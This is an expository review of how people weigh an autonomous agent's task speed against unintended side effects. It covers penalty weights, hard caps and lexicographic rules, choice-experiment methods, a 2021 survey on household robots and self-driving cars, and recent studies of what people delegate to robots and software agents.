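# How people trade task completion against unintended harm by autonomous agents

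## Three ways to trade a task against harm, and how to tell them apart

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that works out for itself how to carry out a task a person has set. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, and software that edits files or sends messages. An agent can often finish sooner, or get more done, if it is allowed to cause some damage. A car that drives fast through puddles arrives earlier but splashes people on the pavement, and a robot that pushes a box straight across a living room leaves dirt on the rug. People who own these machines, or live near them, will accept only some of that damage in return for a faster job. Designers need to know how much people will accept and how they decide, because a careful agent needs an objective that includes this trade-off.

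Since the late 2010s, AI safety researchers in computer science have written objectives that trade a task against harm, usually leaving one number for someone else to choose. Economists and psychologists have spent much longer measuring how people trade one good for another, but mostly with train fares, medical treatments and moral dilemmas, and seldom with machines. Few studies of autonomous agents vary both the gain and the harm, so much of the clearest evidence on how people make this trade comes from experiments without such agents. Interpreting that evidence requires some care about the forms a preference can take.

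### The number somebody has to choose

A side effect is an unintended, unwanted change that an agent causes while doing its assigned task. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar sort side effects by properties such as how severe they are, whether anyone can undo them and whether the agent could have avoided them. One of their cases is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Many side effects pose no dilemma. If the robot can go round the mess without doing its job any worse, it should. A dilemma arises when avoiding the side effect interferes with the task, as when every road to the destination has puddles and a car must either slow down or splash water.

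A blanket ban on damage does not work, because some tasks require it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that breaks a vase standing in its shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect. A rule against irreversible changes would also prevent the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the task reward, so that at each step the agent receives $r - \beta d$, where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline state, and $\beta$ sets how much that deviation counts. The penalty outweighs the second or two the robot would save by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

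The same idea is easier to handle as a cost. Write $T(x)$ for the task cost of option $x$, say in minutes, and $H(x)$ for the side effect it causes. The agent picks the option that minimises

$$T(x) + \lambda H(x).$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much task performance the robot will give up to avoid one unit of side effect. If λ is two minutes per dirty rug tile, the robot will take up to two extra minutes to avoid dirtying a tile.

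Someone also has to decide what $H$ counts. No value of λ can make up for a bad choice, and a value measured with one definition of harm does not carry over to another. Krakovna and colleagues show that a measure based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it gives the agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt, because a customer who eats the sushi changes the world irreversibly.

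Even with a sensible measure, the task doesn't determine λ. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units, and they make the penalty depend on the user's tolerance. Someone who wants a clean rug may still accept some dirt if the detour takes ten times as long.

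In practice, researchers have set the penalty weight λ by trying values and watching what the agent does. *SafeLife* is a set of test tasks in which agents build and clear patterns on a grid, and a careless agent wrecks patterns it should have left alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that training with a penalty almost always lowered task performance, so no single value was clearly the best. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to a default of 0.1, because an agent that faces too large a penalty resorts to doing nothing. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) used λ = 10 for two training methods and λ = 2 for a third, after rescaling every variable so that the largest possible change in it incurs a penalty of exactly λ. Values found this way make training work, but they don't measure how many minutes a household would give up for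 a clean rug.

### A weight, a limit or a strict order

Asking people for their λ assumes that they have one. People with a weighted penalty do, because enough task gain always compensates them for a given harm. Their exchange rate is the gain they require to accept one more unit of harm. This rate need not be constant. Someone may mind the sixth dirty tile more than the first and still accept each for enough task gain.

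A hard threshold is a cap on harm that a person won't exceed for any task gain. Among the options within the cap, the person chooses on the task alone. In symbols, they minimise $T(x)$ among the options with $H(x) \le h$, where $h$ is the cap. Researchers who model choices call the general form a conjunctive rule, under which a person considers only the options that meet every one of a set of requirements. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) gives the example of a tenant who looks only at homes below a maximum rent and within a certain distance of work. Under a pure cap, harm within the limit counts for nothing, so a person with a cap of three dirty rug tiles would let the robot dirty all three to save a second.

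A person can also use both caps and weights. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, describe a threshold model in which a person first insists on certain minimum levels, then trades freely among options that meet them. They cite an application to travel choices in which safety mattered most in the first stage, while journey time and tolls mattered in the second. This is a hint that people may treat harm differently from ordinary goods.

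Lexicographic priority ranks aims in a strict order, so the second aim matters only when options tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for machines as maximising one reward and then, subject to that, maximising the next. A harm-first person minimises harm, $H(x)$, and uses time, $T(x)$, only to choose among equally harmful options, while a task-first person does the reverse.

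Strict task-first priority is nearly useless as a safeguard, since two routes rarely take exactly the same time. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein therefore add slack, the loss in task performance that the user allows for the sake of reducing side effects. With slack $\delta$, the agent minimises $H(x)$ among the options with

$$T(x) \le T_{\min} + \delta,$$

where $T_{\min}$ is the time of the fastest option. Task-first with slack turns the cap inside out: a cap budgets the harm and then saves time, while slack budgets the time and then reduces harm. It offers no protection against a harm that would take longer than $\delta$ to avoid, and the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues accordingly calls the task-first approach unsuitable for safety-critical consequences.

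Someone with a strict order has no exchange rate at all. As *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* explains, such a person is never indifferent between two different bundles of goods, so there is no curve of equally good combinations whose slope an economist could measure, and no utility function represents the preference. (The last point holds when the goods vary continuously. Over a short list of options a large enough λ gives the same choices as harm-first priority, which turns out to be a nuisance for anyone trying to detect it.)

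### A box, a rug and three routes

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible, but whose model of the room omits the fact that pushing the box over the rug dirties the rug. In an invented example with three routes, route A takes 10 minutes and dirties 6 rug tiles, route B takes 14 minutes and dirties 2, and route C goes all the way around the rug, takes 30 minutes and dirties none.

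With a weighted penalty, the totals for routes A, B and C are $10 + 6\lambda$, $14 + 2\lambda$ and $30$. A's total is lower than B's when $\lambda < 1$, and B's is lower than C's when $\lambda < 8$. So the robot takes A for weights under 1 minute per tile, B for weights between 1 and 8, and C for weights above 8.

Now suppose an owner picks B. A weight of λ = 2 explains the choice, since the weighted totals are then 22, 18 and 30, and B's is the lowest. A cap of 3 tiles also explains it, because the cap rules out A and B is the faster of the two remaining routes. Task-first priority with 5 minutes' slack explains it too, because only A and B take 15 minutes or less, and B does less damage. The three rules treat damage quite differently, but all lead to B. The choice therefore doesn't reveal which rule the owner follows, however precisely we measure B's 14 minutes and 2 tiles.

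Two more questions will tell them apart. Each changes one number in the original routes. In the first, route B takes 28 minutes instead of 14. In the second, route A dirties 3 tiles instead of 6.

| Rule | Original routes | B takes 28 minutes | A dirties 3 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty, λ = 2 | B | A | A |
| Hard cap of 3 tiles | B | B | A |
| Task-first, 5 minutes' slack | B | A | B |
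| Harm-first | C | C | C |

When route B takes 28 minutes, its weighted cost is 32 against 22 for A, so the owner with the weight chooses A and accepts a dirtier rug. The owner with the cap chooses B, because A exceeds the cap however fast it is. The owner with slack chooses A, the only route within the 15-minute limit. If B instead keeps its original time and A dirties only 3 tiles, A's weighted cost falls to 16, below B's 18, so the owner with the weight chooses A. The owner with the cap also chooses A, because it now meets the cap and is faster. The owner with slack still chooses B, which is within the time limit and cleaner.

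These patterns distinguish the rules themselves, not just the particular values in the table. Once B takes 28 minutes, no constant λ selects it, because the robot takes A for weights below about 3.3 and C for weights above that. An owner who chooses B there cannot have a constant weight. A constant weight also cannot produce B, A, B, because choosing A in the second case requires λ below about 3.3 and choosing B in the third requires λ above 4. However, the patterns don't determine exact parameter values, since any cap from 3 to 5 tiles gives B, B, A, and any slack from 4 minutes to just under 18 gives B, A, B.

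Choosing C three times doesn't prove that an owner is harm-first, because an owner with a weight of 9 minutes per tile or a cap of zero would do the same. To distinguish a harm-first owner from one with a weight, the route round the rug would have to become much slower, or the damage on B much smaller, until the owner with the weight accepted some damage. Even then, a refusal would show only that the owner's weight is above the largest time saving per tile on offer.

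A penalty that rises steeply causes a similar problem. Suppose each extra dirty tile bothers an owner more than the last, so that $H$ dirty tiles are as bad as $0.1H^3$ minutes of delay. Two tiles are then as bad as 0.8 minutes, three as bad as 2.7 and six as bad as 21.6. This owner answers B, B, A, exactly like someone with a cap of 3 tiles, but would accept any amount of dirt to save enough time. A fourth question can tell the two owners apart. Suppose B and C both take an hour, so that route A, with its original 6 dirty tiles, saves 50 minutes. The owner with the steep penalty takes A, while the owner with the cap still refuses it.

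A study therefore has to vary both the gain and the harm for each participant. If it varies only the amount of dirt, a cap and a weight both predict that people will accept a little and refuse a lot. If it puts each question to a different group, it can't record the sequence of choices one person makes, such as B, B, A, which is the evidence it needs.

Ordinary questions seldom distinguish between decision rules, and overlooking this has misled psychologists. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, describe the case of the priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles that considers reasons one at a time and never weighs them together. The study that introduced it compared it with an established weighting model on tasks where the two made the same prediction 89 per cent of the time.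 When later researchers added tasks on which the predictions differed, the heuristic did far worse. Jekel and colleagues recommend working out in advance what each rule predicts for every possible question, then asking the questions on which the predictions differ most. However, questions chosen this way may be unlike the ones people meet in life, and people may use different rules to answer them.

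### Choice experiments

Researchers usually measure such trades with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly among options whose features vary. Their choices are used to estimate how much weight they give each feature. In one of the Norwegian surveys that Killi and colleagues analysed, a car commuter was asked to choose between a 33-minute trip costing €1.80 and a 27-minute trip costing €2.26 that came with less traffic information. If we ignore the difference in information, the faster trip saves six minutes for an extra 46 cents, or €4.60 an hour, so the choice shows whether the commuter values an hour saved at €4.60 or more.

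Each choice therefore puts a bound on a person's exchange rate, λ, and several choices can narrow the range. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) set out this logic for time and money in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, and it also applies to the rug. An owner who prefers B to A accepts 4 more minutes to spare 4 tiles, so λ is at least 1 minute per tile. The same owner rejects another 16 minutes to spare the last 2 tiles, so λ is at most 8. If an owner chooses C every time, we learn only a lower bound.

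People of that last kind are common. In a Danish survey that Hess and colleagues re-analysed, 2,197 travellers chose up to eight times between two routes that differed only in time and cost. Of these travellers, 15.9 per cent always took the cheaper route and 5.7 per cent always took the faster one. Excluding either group changed the results considerably. The full sample valued an hour of travel at about 38 kroner, but the figure rose to 56 without the people who always chose the cheaper route and fell to 28 without those who always chose the faster one. Individual answers were also noisy. More than half the respondents contradicted themselves at least once, for instance by paying a high price for saved time in one question and refusing a lower price in another. A single stray choice therefore can't show that someone isn't following a particular rule, and a test like the one with three routes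 needs several questions of each type.

Most analysts deal with the noise by fitting a logit model. The model gives every option a utility, here $U = -aT - bH + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random term. Fitting it means finding the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the recorded choices most probable, and the ratio $b/a$ is the estimate of λ. The procedure always returns a number, whether or not anyone in the sample was weighing $T$ against $H$. *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* (van de Kaa, 2017) notes that nearly all such studies assume every respondent weighs attributes against each other, and so cannot show how many people do something else.

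Evidence from transport suggests that people who never trade usually don't have a strict order of priorities. In three Norwegian surveys, between 21 and 41 per cent of people answered any given block of questions as though only one feature mattered. But the surveys offered narrow ranges, normally 25 per cent above and below the respondent's usual trip. In the car commuters' survey, 77 per cent of the one-feature answers came from people who had earlier called the range of that feature "very important", against 42 per cent among those who traded. Only about a third of the commuters who answered by one feature said afterwards that one feature had decided their choices. Richer people were more likely to answer by travel time alone, as expected if they would give up a lot of money to save time. Killi and colleagues conclude that most of these respondents would have traded, but only at rates more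 extreme than the surveys offered, though they cannot rule out that some were simplifying a tedious task. In *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, Cairns and van der Pol (2004) suggest that people in health research who seem not to trade may likewise never have been offered the right trade-off, and propose asking them again with further offers.

Van de Kaa looked directly for other rules in 7,147 questionnaires from Dutch travel surveys of 1988 and 1997. Each respondent had chosen between two trips twelve times, which allows 4,096 possible sequences, but fewer than 1 per cent of those sequences accounted for more than 80 per cent of respondents. Most sequences on their own fitted several rules. He could still tell the rules apart for groups, though not for individuals, by considering which rule people would be expected to use given their income and free time.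 Weighted trade-offs, with losses counting for more than gains, explained most of the behaviour, and strict orders and thresholds added hardly anything. This is good evidence about how people trade time against money, which they do routinely, but weaker evidence about injury or damage to other people's property, where many would say that there should be a limit rather than a trade-off.

### Stated and actual choices

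Nearly all of these surveys record what people say they would choose. The gap between that and what they do when the consequences are real is called hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects a range of definitions, most of which compare stated willingness to pay with real payments.

In the experiments of *What we say and what we do*, participants hurt someone for money more often when both the money and the harm were real than when they were hypothetical. People had predicted that real conditions would make others much less willing. The paper's explanation is that aversion to harm loses influence as a large reward becomes more vivid. If the result carries over to robots, a questionnaire will overstate λ, and people will trade away some of the limits they declare. It may not carry over, because an owner who lets a robot take the short route is further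 from the damage than someone who inflicts it, and the reward is usually a few minutes saved.

The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers. Researchers often start with practice questions that teach respondents how to trade. *Guidance or Misdirection?* reviews evidence that this training can anchor people on the first levels they see and shift the prices they state afterwards. Starting with a faint smudge on a rug might well produce a different exchange rate between task completion and harm than starting with a ruined rug.

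### Smooth averages and sharp limits

Suppose ten people each have a hard cap on the number of tiles they will let a shortcut dirty. The first person's cap is one tile, the second's is two, and so on up to ten. If a shortcut that saves 20 minutes dirties one tile, all ten people accept it. Nine accept it if it dirties two tiles, five if it dirties six, and one if it dirties ten. The group's acceptance rate falls evenly as the number of dirtied tiles rises, so a graph of it looks as if people were weighing minutes against tiles, even though none of them is.

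Ten people with no caps, whose weights range from about 2 to about 13 minutes per tile, can produce exactly the same graph. If the time saved doubles to 40 minutes, eight of the people with weights accept six dirty tiles, while the number of people with caps who do so stays at five. A mixed group would fall somewhere in between and would look, on average, like people with moderate weights.

Psychologists who study learning ran into this problem long ago. The average learning curve rises smoothly, and for decades they assumed that individuals learn that way too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks on which the group curves followed a mathematical law, but a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 per cent of the participants. The rest improved in steps. *Slow or sudden*, a review of work on animals, also reports that averaging hides how abruptly many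 individuals go from novice to expert.

A partial remedy is to let a statistical model assign people to different rules as well as different weights. Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011), in *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, did this with 1,676 of the Danish travellers, about 19.6 per cent of whom had answered by cost alone or time alone. Once weights could vary from person to person, the model put only about 9.6 per cent in the strict-order classes and treated the others as people with extreme but finite values of time. Adding those classes also halved the estimated spread in the value of time, so much of the apparent variety in taste may have been variety in rules. However, it improved the fit by only about 10 units of log-likelihood, compared with more than 1,500 from letting the weights vary.

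The results of a model that sorts people by decision rule depend on which rules the analyst includes. In *Maximizing Utility or Avoiding Losses?*, a study of how people choose a neighbourhood, the first model put 17 per cent of the sample in a class that adds up advantages and 83 per cent in a class that minimises regret. A second model, with two regret-minimising classes and no class that adds up advantages, fitted the same choices better.

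## A survey about a household robot and a self-driving car

The most direct evidence on how people regard an agent's side effects comes from two online surveys, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) give the fullest account of the results in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. With Roberts, they also wrote a short paper on the surveys, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*, for the 2021 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

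The surveys were meant to check the assumptions behind a method called environment shaping, in which a person makes small changes to an agent's surroundings so that the agent does less damage while doing its task much as before. In the box and rug example, the owner could lay a protective sheet over the rug. This adds a fourth option to the three routes, in which the owner buys a sheet and the robot takes route A in 10 minutes without dirtying any tiles. The method is useful only if owners mind minor damage and will go to some trouble to prevent it, so the surveys tested both. This explains much of what the questions left out. A sheet doesn't slow the robot down, so there was little need to ask how much delay people would accept.

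### Recruitment and scenarios

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a first questionnaire about their English and their familiarity with AI systems. They then invited 300 people over 30 to take the main surveys, citing earlier research that people of this age are less likely to game a questionnaire. After discarding incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, they had 180 valid responses to each survey. The abstract of the CHI paper and Saisubramanian's slides for a talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, both give 183, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

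Participants considered three side effects. The household robot sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The car gives its passengers a bumpy ride by driving fast over potholes, or jerks them forward by braking hard at stop signs. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein treat the bumps as mild and the hard braking as relatively severe, but neither as a safety risk. In each survey, participants picked the options closest to their own attitude and rated their tolerance from 1 to 5, with 5 the most tolerant.

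| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (water on the wall) | 87.77% (bumps); 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Mean tolerance score, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
| Tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust in the system's abilities unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the effect continues | 34.44% | 42.78% |
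| Would fit a protective sheet or a pothole sensor | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Would buy it, among those willing to fit it | 64.39% ($10 sheet) | 62.04% ($50 sensor) |

### How far tolerance depends on the harm and the person

The clearest result is the 30-point gap between the two driving effects. The same 180 people answered both questions, so at least 55 would put up with the bumps but not the braking. Sampling error on each percentage is about 5 to 7 points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

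Severity alone may not explain the gap. Hard braking differs from a bumpy ride in other ways: a passenger may worry that the car behind will run into them, a city trip can involve many stop signs, and a car that can't stop smoothly may seem to drive badly. People may also blame the road rather than the car for bumps from potholes. Tolerance very probably falls as harm gets worse, but this survey's evidence for that is one comparison between two scenarios, which the researchers themselves ranked by severity.

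People also differed widely. The confidence interval around the robot's mean score implies a standard deviation of about 1.35, close to the 1.41 that an even spread over the five scores would give. Nearly every level of tolerance must therefore have been common, so the mean of 3.06 doesn't describe a typical owner. The car scores were somewhat closer together, with a standard deviation of about 1.14. Some of this variation may come from how people use rating scales, because two people with the same tolerance can choose different scores. At least 19 people said they would tolerate the water on the wall but gave a tolerance score of only 1 or 2.

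The answers about trust suggest that some of the tolerance is provisional. Almost 88 per cent would tolerate the bumps, but only about 51 per cent said their trust in the car was unaffected. So at least 37 per cent would tolerate the bumps even though their trust had already fallen or would fall if nothing improved. For the robot, the figure is at least 24 per cent. This matters, Saisubramanian argues, because people who lose trust in a system may stop using it even when it does the job better than a person would. Some owners may accept a wet wall now because they expect an update to fix the problem. If so, a designer who treats their tolerance as permanent would set the penalty too low.

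Many people would also pay to reduce an effect they tolerate. Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives about 57 per cent of the car sample who would buy the $50 sensor and about 48 per cent of the robot sample who would buy the $10 sheet. The paper states only for the sheet that the buyers are a share of those willing to fit it. The same is probably true of the sensor, because 62.04 per cent matches 103 out of 166, which is about the number willing to fit it, and matches no whole number out of the full 180. Only about 12 per cent of the car sample would not tolerate the bumps, so at least 45 per cent must both tolerate them and be willing to pay $50 to reduce them. The equivalent share for the robot is at least about 24 per cent.

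The people in this overlap seem to give some weight to harm they find tolerable, since a person who followed a pure cap would not spend $50 to remove bumps that were already within the limit. They might have a cap as well, set above the harms in the survey. They might also want the sensor for another reason, such as sparing the car's suspension, in which case the purchase is weaker evidence of how they weigh the bumps.

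### Why the answers give no exchange rate

Suppose two owners both say they would tolerate a wet wall. One would accept it to have the floor clean a minute sooner, the other only if a robot that kept the walls dry took all afternoon. Their exchange rates are very different, but they give the same answer because the question doesn't specify how much time the spraying saves. It also doesn't specify how often the spraying happens, so a third owner who would return the robot if it sprayed the wall more than once a week could give that answer too. The survey therefore can't measure an owner's exchange rate or locate a cap on how often they would accept the spraying.

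A participant who isn't told about an alternative may also assume there is none. In their overview of the field, Saisubramanian and colleagues remark that users may accept a system once they recognise that its side effects are unavoidable. A participant who sees no alternative is choosing between a robot that sprays the wall and no robot at all, and will tolerate much more than someone who imagines a slower robot that keeps the wall dry.

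A score out of 5 also has no units, so 3.06 can't be converted into minutes per splash. The simulations in the same paper use a different kind of number. Crossing a square of the map counts 1 against the car at high speed and 2 at low speed, and driving fast over a pothole brings a penalty of 2 if the pothole is shallow and 5 if it is deep. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use these values to test their algorithm. They did not derive them from the 180 participants' answers, and could not have.

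According to Saisubramanian, the researchers also asked whether people would accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid the side effects. People were "generally willing", and more so for the car. Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also go out of their way to avoid a bumpy road. The slides give no percentages or lengths of delay.

Still, the result rules out strict task-first priority for the people who said yes, because someone following that rule would refuse even a slightly longer route. Their answers are consistent with a weighted penalty, a cap, harm-first priority, or task-first priority with slack. Asking the same question with a few specific delays would have put bounds on λ, as the choices among the three routes did.

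### Whose harm, and how bad

All three side effects fall mainly on the person who benefits from the task. The passenger who gets bumped also arrives sooner, and the owner whose wall gets wet also gets a clean floor. But in the group's puddle example, the splash hits people on the pavement. People who share in the benefit may be more forgiving than bystanders, and owners may forgive harm to themselves more readily than they think they should forgive harm to a stranger. The survey can't test either possibility.

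The scenarios are also mild compared with some real cases, since water on a wall usually dries. A collection of incidents on a website at Oregon State University includes a robot vacuum cleaner that chipped the paint off the bottoms of doors, and another that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, who needed the fire department to free her. Some other entries involve harm to people who hadn't asked the system to do anything. For example, when Facebook updated its automated moderation software in 2020, it wrongly blocked advertisements from many small businesses. The 76.66 per cent figure is not a sound basis for conclusions about cases like these. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein deliberately excluded safety-critical harm because their method always puts the task first, and a hard limit is most plausible for the harms they excluded.

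Excluding everyone under 30 may have improved the quality of the answers, but it also removed many young adults, and we can't tell from the survey whether they would be more or less tolerant. People who do paid tasks online are probably more at ease with software than the general public. The questions were also hypothetical, and few people in 2021 had ridden in a driverless car, so most participants had to imagine both the jolt and the convenience. It is hard to say which way this biased the results, because a jolt may be worse in person than on a screen, but someone who has just gained a free evening from a robot may be more willing to forgive the wet wall.

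### Can a $10 sheet supply a price?

The purchase answers are the only ones in the survey with a unit attached, so it is tempting to use them to estimate λ. The theory in the paper suggests how. In the model of Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, a person compares the side effects in the present environment, $N_0$, with those that would remain after a change, $N_1$, and values the change at

$$U = (N_0 - N_1) - C,$$

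where $C$ is its cost. The model assumes that the cost and the side effects have the same units. If we measure both in dollars, someone who buys the sheet must think that the splashes it prevents are at least as bad as losing $10.

To get from there to minutes, suppose the sheet prevents $n$ splashes before it wears out, and the owner would pay $v$ dollars to have the robot finish one minute sooner. For a buyer, each splash is then at least as bad as $C/n$ dollars, and so

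$$\lambda \ge \frac{C}{nv}.$$

If the sheet prevents $n = 100$ splashes and a minute of the robot's time is worth $v = 25$ cents to the owner, or \$15 an hour, a buyer's λ is at least 0.4 minutes per splash. If the sheet prevents 10 splashes, the bound rises to 4 minutes. If it prevents 100 but the robot works while the owner is out, so a minute of its time is worth one cent, the bound is 10 minutes. The survey doesn't specify $n$ or $v$, and reasonable guesses about them change the bound by a factor of 10 or more.

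The car example requires one less guess, because transport economists often measure the value of a passenger's time. The sensor detects potholes and limits the car's speed, so it lengthens the journey as well as costing $50. If the car loses $s$ minutes at each pothole, a buyer's λ is at least $s + C/(nv)$. With 1,000 potholes over the life of the sensor, time valued at 25 cents a minute and a loss of 5 seconds at each pothole, the minimum is 17 seconds per pothole. The 92.5 per cent who would fit the sensor were accepting a slower ride for a smoother one, but they weren't told how much slower.

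This reasoning also assumes that the device removes the side effect completely, that people want it for no other reason, and that any effort of fitting it is included in $C$. People must also mean what they say about paying, and stated payments often exceed real ones. Refusals are harder to interpret than purchases. A refusal would put an upper bound on λ if cost were the only objection, but in the question about the sheet, the manufacturer had not provided one, and some people who refused may have thought the manufacturer should.

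The two prices may not be comparable with each other either. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that many users will pay for the change if it is affordable relative to the cost of the system. If so, people judged $50 against the price of a car and $10 against the price of a robot vacuum cleaner, and their answers partly reflect what they consider a reasonable price for an accessory. That could explain why nearly the same share of willing participants would buy each device, although one costs five times as much.

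The most serious problem is that the calculation assumes a weighted penalty. An owner whose cap is zero splashes would also buy the sheet, and might have paid $100 for it, because the robot is unusable without it. The formula would give this owner a λ of at least 24 seconds, even though no amount of time saved would make a wet wall acceptable. Asking the same people about several prices would show how much money they would give up, but only a question about the robot's speed can show whether they would accept some damage in exchange for faster work.

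For these reasons, the purchase answers are best read as rough evidence that people would pay to avoid minor side effects. Just under half of the robot sample would pay $10 for the sheet, so the median stated price is probably near that figure. The median for the sensor is probably a little above $50. A designer could reasonably use these figures to decide whether to sell a protective sheet, but they would be a poor basis for setting λ.

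### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the surveys or added the missing amounts of time. In their 2022 journal article, Saisubramanian and colleagues cited the surveys only for the finding that people will make small changes to their surroundings, and they left each user's tolerance unspecified. They suggested showing users the results of several amounts of slack and letting them choose. Asking this in a survey would supply much of what is missing. The more recent refereed articles that Oregon State University lists from Saisubramanian's laboratory are about methods for agents, such as choosing what feedback to ask people for (2024) and planning with ordered aims (2025).

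Other researchers have since studied software agents. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) collects problems that users of web-browsing agents reported. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people with programming skills each judged 10 situations in which an agent had already done some harm on a computer, such as sending a spam email, and rated how different agents responded. Their ratings of these cleanup attempts could help define harm, since damage that an agent repairs well should presumably count for less. But the participants were never asked whether they would accept the damage in return for a faster job.

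A study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) comes closer to a real trade than the 2021 surveys, because participants had to give up some of the task to get better conduct. It covers assistants that offer help without being asked, in four settings: planning study time, shopping for groceries, changing a delivery and writing an email. In one comparison for each setting, participants chose between an assistant that did all the work but intervened to the wrong degree, for instance by only making a suggestion when the user wanted it to act, and one that intervened to the right degree but missed a few details. In two of the settings the user wanted to approve actions beforehand, and in the other two the user was happy for the assistant to act alone. The first two are more relevant here, because an assistant that acts without permission can cause a side effect, while one that acts too little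 only leaves work undone. Each comparison sets one amount of missing work against one kind of misjudged intervention, so a choice shows which bothered the participant more, but not how much more missing work would have changed their mind.

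## What people hand over to household robots and software agents

People who hand a job to an agent get the work done but accept some risk that the agent will do it badly or damage something. We should be able to learn something about how they weigh the two from which jobs they hand over and which they keep. Researchers published many studies of these decisions in 2025 and 2026, some about imagined robots and some with software that people actually used.

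Most of the studies change the task from one question to the next and leave the benefit vague, so they can't show whether people weigh the drawbacks of delegating against the benefit or refuse to delegate whatever the benefit. Two projects varied both a benefit and a cost of delegating, and both found that people, at least on average, gradually traded one off against the other. One large survey found that people would keep some work from a machine even if it did the job better and more cheaply. Records of how people supervise coding agents in daily use cover far more decisions than any survey, but they provide little evidence of how much harm people accept.

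### More control as the risk rises

For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 people at an American university, all under 35 and most of them women, and described four versions of a household robot to them. The first acts entirely on its own. The second also acts on its own, but learns each job from its owner's demonstrations. A hired professional steers the third remotely, and the owner steers the fourth. Participants ranked the four versions for a series of household tasks, and Yang and colleagues analysed the rankings for six of those tasks.

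People preferred the two versions that act on their own for watering plants and fetching the mail. They overwhelmingly ranked the owner-steered robot first for making a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medicine after the owner's surgery, and the fully autonomous one came last. The owner-steered robot was also the most frequent first choice for feeding the dog and playing board games with a sick mother. Some of the reasons for these last two choices were unrelated to damage. For example, one participant thought the mother would feel less lonely if a person was steering the robot.

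The answers about the snack and the medicine don't establish a hard limit, because an owner who gives harm a single constant weight against time would answer the same way. Suppose that steering the robot takes 10 minutes of the owner's time and that the robot, left alone, makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 jobs. Suppose also that the owner would give up an hour to save a plant and a year to spare the child an allergic reaction. The expected loss from leaving the robot alone is then 3.6 seconds for watering the plants and almost nine hours for making the snack, so the owner steers it only for the snack. To find a limit, the study would have had to make autonomy more valuable, for instance by having steering take all afternoon, but the descriptions didn't specify how long it takes.

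In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied a real software agent instead of an imagined robot. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks on a computer filled with invented documents. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask first. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to be asked first reached 4.65, the highest for any task. The ratings did not shift this way when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although the students had more to lose from a mistake.

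Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is both irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but each kind of task appeared only once. The email was also the only task that required the agent to contact somebody, while the submission check only involved picking out a file and looking for missing materials.

The students often regretted that the agent had acted without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. A designer has to decide whether $H$ should count acting without permission, since it seems to bother people even when nothing goes wrong. The regret doesn't establish a hard limit, though, because approving one email takes a few seconds, and a student who insists on it might stop insisting if the agent had 200 to send.

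*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these surveys. It covered 45 tasks, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. "None" made up 16.0 per cent of the answers and "The entire amount" 15.0 per cent, with the rest spread fairly evenly across the options in between. "None" made up 31.8 per cent of the answers for mental health tasks and 10.4 per cent for travel tasks.

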